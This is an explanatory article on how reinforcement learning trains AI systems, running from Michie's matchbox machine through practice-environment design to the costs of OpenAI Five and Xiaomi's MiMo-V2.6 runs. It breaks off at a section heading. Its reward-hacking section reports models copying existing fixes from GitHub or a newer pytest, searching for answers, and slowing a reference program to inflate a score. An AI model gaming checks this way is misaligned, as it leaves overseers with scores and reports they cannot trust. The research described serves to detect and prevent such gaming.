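# Learning by trial, error and restart: why AI systems can practise far faster than people, and what follows for their rate of improvement

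## What learning by trial, error and restart means

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by having it try a task, scoring the result, and then changing the program so that the choices that led to a high score become more likely and other choices less likely. This cycle repeats, sometimes millions of times. People only have to be able to tell a good result from a bad one; they don't have to show the program the right move, or even know it. Researchers have trained game-playing machines this way since about 1960, and in the 2020s the method became a standard step in making language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

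An *attempt* is one complete try at a task, from the start to the score. Research papers call it an episode, a rollout or a trajectory. The *environment* is where the attempt takes place, such as a game, a simulator, a sealed-off computer or a room with a robot arm in it. The *reward* is the score, often just 1 for success and 0 for failure. After the reward, the training process adjusts the learner. A *reset* then returns the environment to its starting state for the next attempt, but the learner keeps what it has learned.

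People practise in roughly the same way. A tennis player serves, watches where the ball lands, changes her grip and fetches the ball to serve again. But she cannot practise in a thousand places at once, or go back to how she played before she picked up bad habits. Engineers can do both with a program, by running many copies of it and restoring a saved version.

### A machine made of matchboxes

The easiest example to follow is a learning machine that ran without a computer. Donald Michie, who had worked with Alan Turing at the wartime code-breaking centre at Bletchley Park, was lecturing in surgical science at Edinburgh by 1960. That post gave him little access to computer time, so, as Rodney Brooks recounts in *Machine Learning Explained*, he built it out of matchboxes. He called it MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine. It plays noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and always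 moves first.

Each box represents one position that the machine can face on its turn. Positions that are rotations or mirror images of each other share a box, which reduces the number of boxes to 287 according to Michie (1963), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, or 304 according to Brooks. Inside each box are coloured beads, with one colour for each square where the machine could play. To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it so that a V-shaped partition catches one bead, whose colour determines the move. A colour that makes up half the beads in a box comes up half the time, and the machine's skill consists entirely of these proportions.

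Michie started the opening box with four beads for each possible move, the second-turn boxes with three, the third-turn boxes with two and the fourth-turn boxes with one. An empty board has only three distinct openings (a corner, the middle of an edge or the centre), so the first box holds twelve beads and each opening has a one-in-three chance. During a game the operator leaves every used box open, with its drawn bead beside it. When the game ends, he changes the beads by a fixed rule. The percentages below are calculated from Michie's numbers for an opening box and a fourth-turn box, each with three possible moves.

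| Result | What happens at each open box | Chance of the same opening next time (was 33%) | Chance of the same fourth move next time (was 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | The drawn bead goes back with three more of its colour | 7 beads of 15, or 47% | 4 beads of 6, or 67% |
| Draw | The drawn bead goes back with one more | 5 beads of 13, or 38% | 2 beads of 4, or 50% |
| Loss | The operator keeps the drawn bead | 3 beads of 11, or 27% | 0 beads of 2, or 0% |

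The last column changes much more than the one before it. Michie intended this because he reasoned that the later a move comes in a lost game, the more likely it is to have caused the loss. The rules contain nothing about getting three in a row. The human opponent judges who has won, and only the result reaches the boxes.

Michie played 220 games against the machine. Gardner (1962), in *How to build a game-learning machine*, reported that it was drawing steadily after the twentieth game. Michie therefore began playing unsound moves to try to trap it. This worked for a while, but he gave up after losing eight games out of ten.

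This was one tournament against one opponent, the inventor, and Brooks doubts that it is typical. Neither he nor the others whose computer simulations he looked at saw the matchboxes do so well so soon. He suspects that Michie chose his games to teach the matchboxes, which is plausible, since Michie wrote that learning against random play takes far longer than learning against an expert.

The machine can also get stuck. If enough losses empty a box, the machine has no bead to draw and forfeits the game. Scroggs (2015), in *MENACE*, notes that this can happen even to the opening box against a skilled player, and advises starting over with more beads in the early boxes. That restarts the learner, unlike wiping the grid between games, which restarts only the game. If Michie had recorded the contents of every box when the machine was playing well, he could have rebuilt that version whenever a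 later one went wrong. Engineers call such a saved copy a *checkpoint*.

### From beads to weights

A matchbox machine needs a separate box for each position, so the number of boxes soon becomes impractical. Gardner found that even chess on the smallest board that allows every legal move would need far too many. What the machine learns in one position also doesn't carry over to others. If the beads in one box change to make completing a diagonal more likely, the beads in every other box stay as they were.

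Modern systems replace the boxes with a neural network, a long calculation made of multiplications and additions. It takes a list of numbers describing the situation and produces a probability for each possible choice. The adjustable numbers inside the calculation, called *weights*, determine these probabilities, as the bead counts did in Michie's machine. Brooks counts 1,087 adjustable numbers in the matchbox machine, one for each colour in each box, while large language models have billions.

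An *update* is one change to the weights, computed from a batch of attempts. Michie's operator knew which boxes to open, but in a network almost every weight affects every choice. So for each weight, the computer calculates whether raising or lowering it slightly would have made the choices in successful attempts more probable, then moves it a small step in that direction. For unsuccessful attempts, it moves the weight in the direction that makes those choices less probable. Because different situations share the same weights, an update based on one position also changes what the network does in similar positions. This is the great advantage over matchboxes, but a step that improves the network's choices in one position can make them worse in another.

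The size of each adjustment also matters, as Michie found as soon as he had a computer version. In two trial runs against a random opponent, the program never settled into faultless play. He blamed reinforcements that were too strong, so that the machine "jumped to premature conclusions" and never entirely got rid of them. He also had the program judge each game against the average of past games, because a draw should earn a reward when the machine usually loses and a penalty when it usually wins. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes a training method that uses much the same idea. A language model produces a group of answers to a problem, and the update makes the better-than-average answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

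### How language models come to be trained by trial and error

A language model gets most of its knowledge from an earlier stage, *pre-training*, which involves no attempts in this sense. The computer runs through an enormous body of text one *token* (a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word) at a time and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. After "The capital of France is", the weights shift to favour "Paris". *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, says this stage gives a model its broad knowledge of the world but does not make it follow instructions. Developers usually teach it to do that next, by training it on written examples of instructions and good responses.

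The next stage is reinforcement learning, which *DéjàQ* (2026) describes in terms similar to Michie's. The text so far is the position, each new token is a move, and the finished answer earns a 1 or a 0. A program scores a mathematics answer by comparing it with the known answer, and scores code by running it against a set of tests. The usual method also subtracts a penalty when the model drifts far from a reference copy.

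Only this last stage, reinforcement learning, is trial and error. Pre-training also involves guessing and correction, but the model is predicting an existing text. The correction gives it the right token after every guess, and the text continues the same way whatever the model predicted. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own earlier choices, good or bad, and at the end it gets a score that doesn't show what a better answer would have been. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) draws the same distinction between imitating an expert's worked solution and maximising the reward on the model's own output.

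The order of the stages matters too. Michie's boxes began with equal numbers of beads of each colour, so the first games were random. A language model begins reinforcement learning after training on a large amount of human writing, so many of its first attempts are sensible. Without that earlier training, it would hardly ever produce a correct proof, and there would be little to reward.

Mellum 2, a language model from 2026, is an example of both the sequence and a restart. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers finished training with two runs of reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. One run started from a saved copy of the model prepared for following instructions. The other started again from a different saved copy, prepared for longer reasoning, and used harder problems, and the two runs never shared weights.

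Other systems, like the matchboxes, learned to play games by trial and error. At IBM in the 1950s, Arthur Samuel wrote a draughts program that adjusted how it evaluated positions, and Brooks reports that it outplayed Samuel after eight to ten hours of experience. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, combined trial and error with a neural network to build a backgammon program that played at the level of the best humans. In the 2010s DeepMind's DQN learned Atari games, taking screen images as input and choosing joystick positions as its moves. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) uses this design as its standard example. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat champions at Go, and OpenAI Five used the approach to play Dota 2, a team video game. Researchers then applied it to language models, which work with text instead of a game.

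### Attempts, experience and clock time

People often conflate three quantities when they describe how fast machines learn. The *number of attempts* is how many complete tries the learner has had. The *amount of experience* is how much happened in those tries, measured, for example, in moves, video frames, tokens or hours of play. *Clock time* is how much real time passed while the machine learned.

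Michie's tournament shows the difference between attempts, experience and clock time. It consisted of 220 attempts, each a single game. At three or four beads a game, the machine's experience was between 660 and 880 choices. By Scroggs's account, the tournament took 16 hours, or a little over four minutes a game. Michie then had the machine simulated on a Pegasus 2 computer, which played both sides at about a game a second. At that rate, 220 games take less than four minutes, some 260 times faster than by hand, with about the same amount of experience. When both sides were learning, they reached near-expert play within minutes, after a few hundred games. The computer sped up play without increasing how much was learned from each game.

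Two systems can also make the same number of attempts but differ a thousandfold in experience, because attempts vary in length. A language model may write thousands of tokens on one mathematics problem and receive only a single score of 1 or 0 at the end. Running copies in parallel adds experience without adding time, so a hundred copies that each play for an hour gather a hundred hours of play.

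None of the three shows how much the learner has learned. That is measured by *sample efficiency*, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, lists it separately from efficiency in clock time. Brooks's simulations show why the number of games alone can mislead. Before any training, the matchbox machine lost 76% of its games against a perfect player. After 4,000 practice games against an opponent who moved at random, it still lost 72% of its games against the perfect player. When it practised against the perfect player instead, about 200 games were usually enough for it to draw every time. But it never won during that training, so it was never rewarded for a winning move. Against an opponent who played a random move a quarter of the time, it won 38% of its games, compared with 56% for a machine that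 had practised against that opponent.

Even 200 games is a lot by human standards for learning noughts and crosses, which Brooks thinks an adult would pick up from a few examples. But Gardner had already written in 1962 that a chess program playing continuously against itself would soon gather far more experience than any human player, simply because it was fast.

Whether a machine's speed makes up for learning so little from each attempt depends on how long an attempt takes. If a machine needs a thousand times as many attempts as a person but gets through them ten thousand times as fast, it reaches the same skill in a tenth of the time, and the extra attempts hardly matter except for the electricity they use. If each attempt means growing a crop or waiting for a customer to reply, the machine has to wait as long as a person would, and needing a thousand times as many attempts makes learning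 this way impractical unless it can run a great many at once. Lu and colleagues put the dividing line in about the same place. They say that in simulation the limits are usually the size of the model and the computing power, while in a real environment the limit is often how much the learner gets out of its data.

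## Building practice tasks that can be scored and reset

Noughts and crosses is easy for a machine to practise. Wiping the grid returns the game to its start, anyone can see who has won, and even random moves sometimes win. Most paid work lacks at least one of these properties. Before a language model can practise repairing software or filing expense reports, someone has to build a version of the job that has all three.

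People who build practice environments usually distinguish the environment from the tasks inside it. An environment might be a working copy of a spreadsheet program. A task is an instruction, such as making a table of revenue by region, together with a *grader*, the program that scores the result. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people at AI developers and specialist start-ups for the research group Epoch AI, report that one spreadsheet copy might support hundreds of tasks. A coding environment more often contains just one.

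### What a task needs

Every attempt at a task has to start from the same state, because training compares the attempts with each other. If one attempt repairs a bug and the next starts with the repaired program, the second scores 1 without fixing anything.

Attempts also need to be isolated from each other. Hundreds may run at once, and if they share a disk, one can delete a file that another needs, or read its answer. Blocking internet access also matters, because the answers to many practice tasks are online.

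Each attempt has to be quick to score. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi on its MiMo language models, describes a training run with about 25,000 attempts per update. The experts who graded office work for *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on tasks from real occupations, averaged over an hour per comparison. At an hour per attempt, a full-time expert would need more than twelve years to grade the attempts for one of Xiaomi's updates. Scoring also has to be repeatable, because training rewards luck if the same answer passes one day and fails the next.

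Finally, some attempts have to succeed and others have to fail. If every attempt at a task gets the same score, comparing them doesn't show which choices were better. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, a group of 16 attempts, the size Xiaomi used, has only a 28% chance of containing at least one success, while a group of 128 has a 92% chance. Once a model passes a task about 70% of the time, a developer might replace the task with a harder one. If no attempt succeeds, the task may be too hard for now or impossible, and one way to find out is to have a person try it without seeing the answer.

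Games, software repair and office work differ on all of these counts.

| | Games | Software repair | Open-ended office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning to the start | Reset the board or simulator | Open a fresh copy of the project | Restore every file, database and program; nobody can unsend a real email |
| Keeping attempts apart | Run separate copies of the game | Give each attempt its own sealed-off computer | Replace shared calendars, accounts and websites with private copies |
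| Scoring | The rules determine the result | Run tests, which may be faulty | Check some facts by program and leave the rest to a person or a model |
| Getting some successes | Choose weaker opponents, or have the program play itself | Choose from a huge supply of past bugs | Add or remove steps, then check that the task is still possible |

Office work is therefore the most expensive to prepare. Barber and Denain cite about $20,000 for a simple copy of a website, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a close copy of a product as complex as the messaging program Slack. Most individual tasks cost $200 to $2,000. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company in this business, that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task during training. If that is right, training on a bad task can waste more money than the task cost to make.

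### Turning a bug report into a practice task

Coding made up 68% of the tasks in Xiaomi's run. Many of these tasks came from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. A typical change there comes with a bug report, the code that fixed the bug (the *reference fix*) and tests, which are small programs that run the code and check what it does. Xiaomi's developers give the model the bug report and the project as it was just before the fix. If the report is too thin, a language model is told to write a fuller description from the reference fix, leaving out details that would reveal the solution. Other tasks began as requests from Xiaomi employees, or as existing functions that the model has to write again from a description.

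Suppose a calendar program wrongly rejects 29 February 2028. One test enters that date and passes if the program accepts it. This test must fail before the reference fix and pass after it. If it passes beforehand, a model can score 1 without changing anything. Another test enters 30 February and passes if the program rejects it. It must pass both before and after the fix, so that a model can't succeed by making the calendar accept every date.

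Some tests give different results on different runs, perhaps because they depend on timing or on which program finishes first. Xiaomi therefore requires the same outcomes across eight reruns. This catches very unstable tests better than slightly unstable ones. A test that wrongly fails 30% of the time has a 6% chance of passing all eight runs, but one that wrongly fails 10% of the time has a 43% chance.

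A test can also give the same result every time and still be wrong. To find such tests, a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) attempts each task four times, and another agent audits the results. The auditor sees the description, the tests, the reference fix and a full log of each attempt. It works out what a correct solution must do, makes its own judgement of the four solutions and compares that with the scores. In the calendar example, if the tests only cover 2028, a leap year, a patch that allows 29 February in every year will pass, and the auditor should flag it as wrongly accepted. If a test requires an error message whose wording isn't in the description, a good patch will fail, and the auditor should flag it as wrongly rejected. Each disagreement marks a task for further review. The auditor is also a model, so it can miss a fault or report one that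 isn't there.

### Copying an office

For office tasks, Xiaomi builds local imitations of the software that reproduce the operations each task needs, including their error messages and the changes they make to stored data. All the data stays on the same machine, and each attempt runs in its own sandbox, a sealed-off space that the system can restore to its original state. A model can therefore delete a customer's records by mistake, score 0 and try again with the records restored.

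The workspace also needs believable contents. One agent plans the files and databases, several others fill them in, and another checks that names, totals and dates agree across them. An agent then explores the finished workspace and writes tasks to suit it. Xiaomi has made thousands of environments this way. Any imitation may behave differently from the original, and a researcher at an AI developer told Barber and Denain that many website copies are too buggy to be useful.

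An office task rarely has one right answer, so the grader uses a *rubric*, a list of criteria that an attempt either meets or doesn't. A program checks criteria such as a value in a database or the format of a file, and a language model judges the more open-ended ones. Xiaomi also checks for changes to unrelated files and tests whether the rubric rejects fake solutions that look right but leave the job undone.

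### How often tests are wrong

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid task as one where every solution that follows the instruction passes and every other solution fails. This standard is demanding, and there is good evidence on how often real tasks fail to meet it. SWE-Bench Pro is a set of coding tasks, 731 of them public, used to compare models. Its tasks come from real projects in much the same way as many of Xiaomi's, so their faults are a fair guide to the faults in such tasks before careful checking.

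In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and five software engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 to be broken, compared with 200 in a separate review that used AI agents supervised by a researcher. Some tests required details that the instructions didn't mention, and others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark to other developers.

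Dan and colleagues went further and repaired the set. They changed 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the total. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the files that run the grading, so the 66% figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of the tasks were broken. But 141 tasks had tests that required something the instructions left out. In another task, the tests covered so little of a new storage feature that a version that never stored anything would have passed. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the suspected faults. When they rewrote an instruction, an engineer who hadn't seen the original had to solve the task using only the new text.

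In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write deliberately wrong patches for 100 of the repaired tasks. For 23 of those tasks, at least one wrong patch still passed. This suggests that the kind of checking Xiaomi describes is necessary but unlikely to find everything.

### Reward hacking

A flawed test does more damage in training than in an ordinary exam. An examiner who accepts a wrong answer gives one student an undeserved mark, but in reinforcement learning that mark also makes similar answers more likely in future. Earning a high score without accomplishing the intended task is called *reward hacking*.

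Xiaomi's developers saw their own models copy existing fixes instead of working them out. Asked to fix a bug in pytest, a tool for testing software, a model installed a newer version of pytest and read the fix there. In other cases it downloaded the project's current code or looked up the discussion in which programmers had settled on the solution. The task is meant to give the model practice at working out repairs. A copied fix may be correct, and a working programmer might well copy one too, but the model is then practising how to find repairs that someone else has already made.

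The large number of attempts is the main strength of machine practice, but it also makes this problem worse. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 finds, by chance, a loophole that is open in every task. Four trial attempts would have a 0.04% chance of finding it, while a batch of 25,000 would have a 92% chance of finding it at least once. A person practising alone might never find it. After the update, the next batch will probably contain more attempts that use the loophole.

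Hard tasks are the most vulnerable to cheating, because when every honest attempt fails, only cheating earns a reward. Models' behaviour after training is consistent with this. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested current coding models on difficult repair tasks in a sealed environment that contained no answer to find. Nearly all of the models searched for one anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks.

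Loopholes are also common. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, told three leading models to pass 1,968 tasks without solving them, and the models managed it on 323 (16%). This shows what models can do when they try to cheat, but is little evidence of how often they would cheat unprompted. Two other findings bear directly on training. Similar tricks worked across many different tasks, so a model that learns a trick on one task can use it on others. Many tasks also had several separate loopholes, so closing one left the others open.

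They also describe a trick on a task that rewards fast programs. The score was the reference program's running time divided by the new program's, so a model could raise its score by slowing down the reference instead of speeding up the new program. Models that couldn't see the grading code never found this trick in 49 attempts, while models that could read the code found it twice. Zero in 49 is still consistent with a true rate of one in a hundred, which would mean 250 cases in a batch of 25,000.

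### What screening achieved at Xiaomi

Xiaomi worked to prevent cheating both before and during the final run. Before reinforcement learning began, the developers trained the model on examples in which it notices that it is about to cheat and goes back to the task. They removed leftover files that might contain the solution, deleted the record of later changes to each project and blocked access to outside copies of the code. Then they ran a "hack agent" in the environments to look for remaining loopholes, and it found many that they hadn't seen in earlier training. They repaired these and ran it again, repeating the process until it found no successful exploit in any environment.

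According to *MiMo-V2.6*, some reward hacking remained in the final run, but confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts throughout for both the larger and the smaller model. A model grader looked for attempts that depended on a leaked or outside answer and set the reward of each confirmed case to 0 before the update, so that these attempts wouldn't teach the model to cheat.

The 2% is the developer's own count and covers only the cases that the checks detected. The number of undetected cases is unknown. At 25,000 attempts per update, 2% also allows for up to 500 confirmed cases in each update. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) notes that finding reward hacking by reading attempts afterwards relies on human experts or model judges, and that both can fail. It instead plants known loopholes in an environment so that a program can record every use of them. This gives a reliable count for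 the planted loopholes, but not for unknown ones.

Rajan's audit is an outside comparison, although it measures something different. He examined published solutions that other developers had used as training examples after they passed their tests. In one collection, he ran 873 solutions alongside the reference fixes, and 19.4% gave a different result in a situation described in the bug report. Many of these differences were harmless, but a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the solutions to be wrong, compared with 5.4% in a second collection and 2.3% in a third. One wrong fix looked for the exact input used in the test and handled it separately, as if the calendar program had a special rule for 29 February 2028. No person checked these verdicts, and a different model marked more solutions in the first collection as wrong.

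It is less clear how much such rewards harm what a model learns. Rajan cites a trial on short programming problems in which training with leaky tests changed scores on problems kept out of training by only 0.20 points. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting models to learn reward hacking through reinforcement learning was harder than expected, perhaps because the models used don't readily carry the habit from one coding problem to another. Barber and Denain write that models have become better at avoiding reward hacking over the past year, though their interviewees still named it as a top concern.

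Copying answers can inflate a model's score. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks, or about two-thirds. The original score didn't show which tasks the model could solve without copying. The team now blocks all network access except to the model itself. It also grades each solution on a fresh copy of the project, so changes made to the sandbox during an attempt can't affect the result.

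### Tasks that resist scoring

Even a sound test only shows whether a program works. Xiaomi found that models which trained on test results alone increasingly wrote code that hid errors, loosened safety checks or added guesses about what the tests might want. Such code can pass and still be a nuisance to whoever has to maintain it. For some coding tasks, Xiaomi therefore has a model grade the quality of the solution and the way the attempt went about it, and multiplies the three scores:

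reward = test result × solution score × behaviour score

An attempt that passes the tests and scores 0.8 and 0.5 gets a reward of 0.4. If it fails the tests, it gets 0 however good it looks, so a model can't earn a reward just by writing a program that looks good to the grader.

Other tasks have no test result to multiply the score by. Two designers can make very different web pages from the same request, and both can be good. Xiaomi's grader first checks whether the page works, follows the instructions and has a sensible layout. It then compares all the model's pages for that request and rewards the clearly better ones. Choosing the better of two pages is often easier than scoring either one out of ten.

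When a model does the grading, its mistakes become part of the reward. In *GDPval*, an automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time when choosing between pieces of office work. That is close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with each other, but even they often disagreed. Rajan asked a model a narrower question, whether newly written tests would catch particular wrong patches. Of the 61 "yes" answers he could check by running code, 30 were wrong.

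A grader's consistent mistakes are more dangerous than its random ones, which mostly add noise. Models can learn to exploit a consistent mistake during training, just as they exploit a faulty test. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from the data company Scale AI, trained models against one grader and then had three other models judge the results. A stronger grader greatly reduced the exploitation but didn't end it. Answers improved on completeness criteria but became less accurate, less concise and worse overall. One would expect this when answers are graded against a list of points to mention, because adding a point can raise the score but cutting a doubtful one usually can't.

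Xiaomi looks for ambiguous criteria by comparing answers from repeated runs of the same model and from different models. The company acknowledges in its report that agreement doesn't prove a criterion measures the right thing, because several models can share the same bias. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to make the criteria harder to exploit by randomly leaving some out at each training step, so that an answer built to satisfy a fixed list is no longer reliably rewarded. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a grader known biases to study how they trigger reward hacking during training.

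Xiaomi doesn't use a score for some open-ended tasks that lack a reliable reward. Its examples of work that is hard to check during training include scientific research, developing a large video game and controlling robots. For such tasks, the developers train a separate "teacher" model on examples of good work. The main model then starts partway through an example and writes its own next step, and the teacher's probabilities for each token guide the update. This gives the main model plenty of correction without anyone having to determine whether the finished job would have succeeded, but the model is learning to match the teacher.

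## Running many attempts at once, and what limits the speed

Once a program can reset and score a task, a developer can fit more practice into a day by running each attempt faster or by running more attempts side by side. Michie sped up each attempt by having his matchbox machine simulated on a computer. OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 relied mostly on running attempts side by side.

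The two methods multiply:

experience per day = number of copies × speed of each copy relative to real time

Multiplying the number of copies by their speed relative to normal gives the days of experience they gather per calendar day. Ten copies at ten times normal speed gather as much as a hundred copies at normal speed. Dividing that experience by the length of one attempt gives the number of attempts per day. If an attempt lasts 45 minutes, one copy at normal speed completes 32 a day and a hundred copies complete 3,200.

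### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. In June 2018, OpenAI reported that its system was playing 180 years of Dota against itself every day. This is as much play as about 65,700 games running non-stop at normal speed, or about 2.1 million complete games a day. OpenAI also gives a figure of 900 years a day, which counts each of the five heroes' experience separately.

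OpenAI's Dota 2 system used 128,000 processor cores and 256 GPUs (chips that do a great many calculations at once) in Google's cloud. Berner, Brockman and colleagues explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that OpenAI ran the games at about half normal speed because slightly more than twice as many then fitted on the same machines. Exactly twice as many games at half speed would have given the same amount of experience, so the gain was small. At half speed, producing 180 years of play a day takes about 131,400 simultaneous games, or roughly one for each core.

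Speed also depends on how much computing the environment needs. Dota's rules fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and a computer needs milliseconds to work out each tick of the game, compared with nanoseconds for a move in chess or Go. OpenAI's earlier program for the much simpler one-against-one version of Dota collected about 300 years of play a day with fewer than half as many cores as the program for the full game. OpenAI also saved computing by giving the network the state of the game as a list of numbers, because drawing the screen for every game would have taken thousands of GPUs.

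In April 2019, OpenAI put the total at about 45,000 years of play over ten months, "for an average of 250 years of simulated experience per day". That average covers only the days when the system was training. Berner and colleagues report that it trained for 180 days, spread over ten months because of restarts and returns to earlier versions, and 45,000 years over 180 days is 250 years a day. Averaged over all ten months, or about 300 days, the rate was about 150 years a day. The lower rate is the better basis for estimating how long a similar project would take.

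By the end, the system had beaten the reigning world champions two games to none and won 99.4% of 7,257 games against members of the public, playing a restricted version of Dota with 17 of the 117 heroes. Even the basics took a huge amount of practice. In the first games the heroes wandered aimlessly, and OpenAI says that they consistently used basic human strategies only after several days. The system played 180 years of Dota a day, so even three days of practice amounted to 540 years.

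### How the copies pool what they learn

All the copies of the network share one set of weights, so each learns from all hundred thousand games instead of only its own. Their games still differ, because each move is a random draw from the network's probabilities, and OpenAI also varied the heroes and some of the items they bought. The newest version played against itself in 80% of games and against an older version in the rest.

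The pooling goes in a cycle:

1. The machines running the games send recent stretches of play to a separate group of GPUs.
2. Each of these GPUs takes a different sample of the play and works out a proposed change to every weight. Researchers call the full list of these changes a *gradient*.
3. The GPUs average their lists, and every GPU makes the same change. If three of them propose +0.4, −0.1 and +0.3 for one weight, the average is +0.2.
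4. The machines running the games fetch the new weights and carry on playing.

After the third step, all the GPUs hold identical weights again, so there is still only one network, which has learned from all the samples. The games received new weights about once a minute, so what the network learned in one game could affect every other game within a few minutes. People cannot merge what they have learned in this way. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, regards the ability to do so as a basic advantage of digital systems.

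At its largest, the system averaged results across 1,536 GPUs. Each GPU handled 120 samples of 16 consecutive moves, for a total of 2.9 million moves per update. One side makes about that many moves in 150 full games, but these came in two-second fragments from many different games. The variety helps because consecutive moments in a single game are so similar that a second one adds little to the first.

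### Why larger batches bring diminishing returns

A single sample is a poor guide to which way the weights should move, because a good move can come in a lost game and a bad one just before the opponent blunders. Averaging many samples cancels much of this noise, and the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent samples.

Suppose the ideal change to some weight is +1, and the estimate from one sample is typically off by 10. Averaging 100 samples leaves an error of about 1, as large as the change itself, so the update is not much better than a guess. Averaging 10,000 samples reduces the error to 0.1, which makes the update much more accurate. Averaging a million reduces it to 0.01, but this takes a hundred times as many attempts and barely changes the update.

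A better estimate justifies a bigger step only up to a point, because it describes only what happens near the current weights. The slope under a walker's feet is similarly a poor guide to the ground a mile away. Beyond that point, the network has to take a step, play some more and measure again.

Berner and colleagues measured this on smaller versions of their system. They compared a batch of about 123,000 moves with one eight times as large. With the larger batch, the system needed only 1/2.5 as many updates to reach the same level of skill. Each update used eight times as much play, so the system needed 3.2 times as much play in total (8 ÷ 2.5). OpenAI could therefore train the system in less time, but the system learned less from each game.

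In a later full-scale run, training with the larger batch reached superhuman play in two months. Berner and colleagues estimate from the 2.5-fold difference that the smaller batch would have taken five months. They suspect it would have taken even longer, because the larger batch's advantage seemed to grow as the network became more skilled. But they measured the 2.5-fold difference only in early training and didn't adjust the step size for each batch size, so the exact ratio may not carry over to other systems.

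Xiaomi ran into the same problem with language models. In early experiments on mixed tasks, its developers found that each attempt contributed less as the batch grew. They responded by changing the *optimizer*, the rule that converts the averaged list into a change in the weights. They replaced AdamW, which adjusts each weight separately, with a variant of Muon, which treats whole blocks of weights together. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, methods of this kind keep more of their efficiency when batches are very large. A better optimizer therefore raises the batch size at which extra attempts stop being worth the computation, so one system's limit may not apply to others.

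### What a large language-model run costs

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026) that Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model team, called the MiMo-V2.6 training probably the largest single reinforcement learning run in the open-source world. This is the company's own claim, and it doesn't cover developers who keep their models and training costs private.

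For each update, Xiaomi's system made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 problems, or 25,088 attempts in all. An attempt was 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long, about the length of a novel, so one update used 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. Training this way cost $2.6 million for the larger of the two models, Pro, and $0.9 million for the smaller, Flash.

The totals in the table depend on the number of updates, which was surprisingly small. They are based on the 30 updates in the timeline in *MiMo-V2.6*, assuming it covers the whole run.

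| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | One update | 30 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Problems, counting repeats | 1,568 | 47,040 |
| Attempts | 25,088 | 752,640 |
| Tokens | 2.7–3.7 billion | 81–111 billion |
| Cost | About $87,000 | $2.6 million |
| Clock time | About 4.2 hours | About 5.2 days |

The clock time in the last row is estimated from the spending rate. Xiaomi showed the run's progress live on a web page. 世界新聞網 reported in *每小時成本超3萬美元 小米MiMo羅福莉直播大模型訓練過程* that Pro had cost $890,000 after one day and 19 hours, or about $20,700 an hour. At that rate, $2.6 million pays for about 126 hours. The Standard's *Xiaomi's AI models training cost over HK$240,000 per hour* gives a cost of up to $31,000 an hour for both models together, which is consistent with the rate for Pro. If the hourly cost changed later in the run, or the page left out time lost to breakdowns, the true duration would differ somewhat.

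Dividing the total cost by the number of attempts in the table gives about $3.45 per attempt, of which $1.51 went on making attempts, $1.50 on updating the weights and $0.44 on grading. The table leaves out groups in which all 16 attempts passed or all 16 failed, because the system discards them. So $3.45 is the cost per attempt the model learned from, and the average cost across all attempts is lower.

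Sixteen of Xiaomi's attempts at one problem cost about $55. Mechanize estimates that computing costs $2,400 per task, which would buy more than forty sets of sixteen attempts at that price. Either other developers return to each task many times, or their attempts cost much more than Xiaomi's.

Berner and colleagues split the costs of OpenAI Five differently, spending about 30% on the GPUs that updated the weights, 30% on the GPUs that chose the moves and 30% on the processors that ran the game. The other 10% included the machines that tested the network's progress. Playing the game therefore took about 60% of the money. Scoring cost almost nothing, whereas Xiaomi spent about $330,000 on grading Pro's attempts.

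The number of updates differs even more. OpenAI Five went through about 220,000 versions of its weights, with 32 updates between each version and the next, or about 7 million in total. Xiaomi's model had about 30 updates, and its score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, still rose from 58.4 to 72.6. The comparison is loose, because each of Xiaomi's updates used thousands of complete attempts at varied tasks. But the starting points explain much of the difference. OpenAI Five began with random weights, whereas Xiaomi's model had already trained on 30 trillion tokens of text, images and sound, and then on examples of agents at work, and could do more than half of the DeepSWE tasks.

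### Why slow attempts hold up a batch

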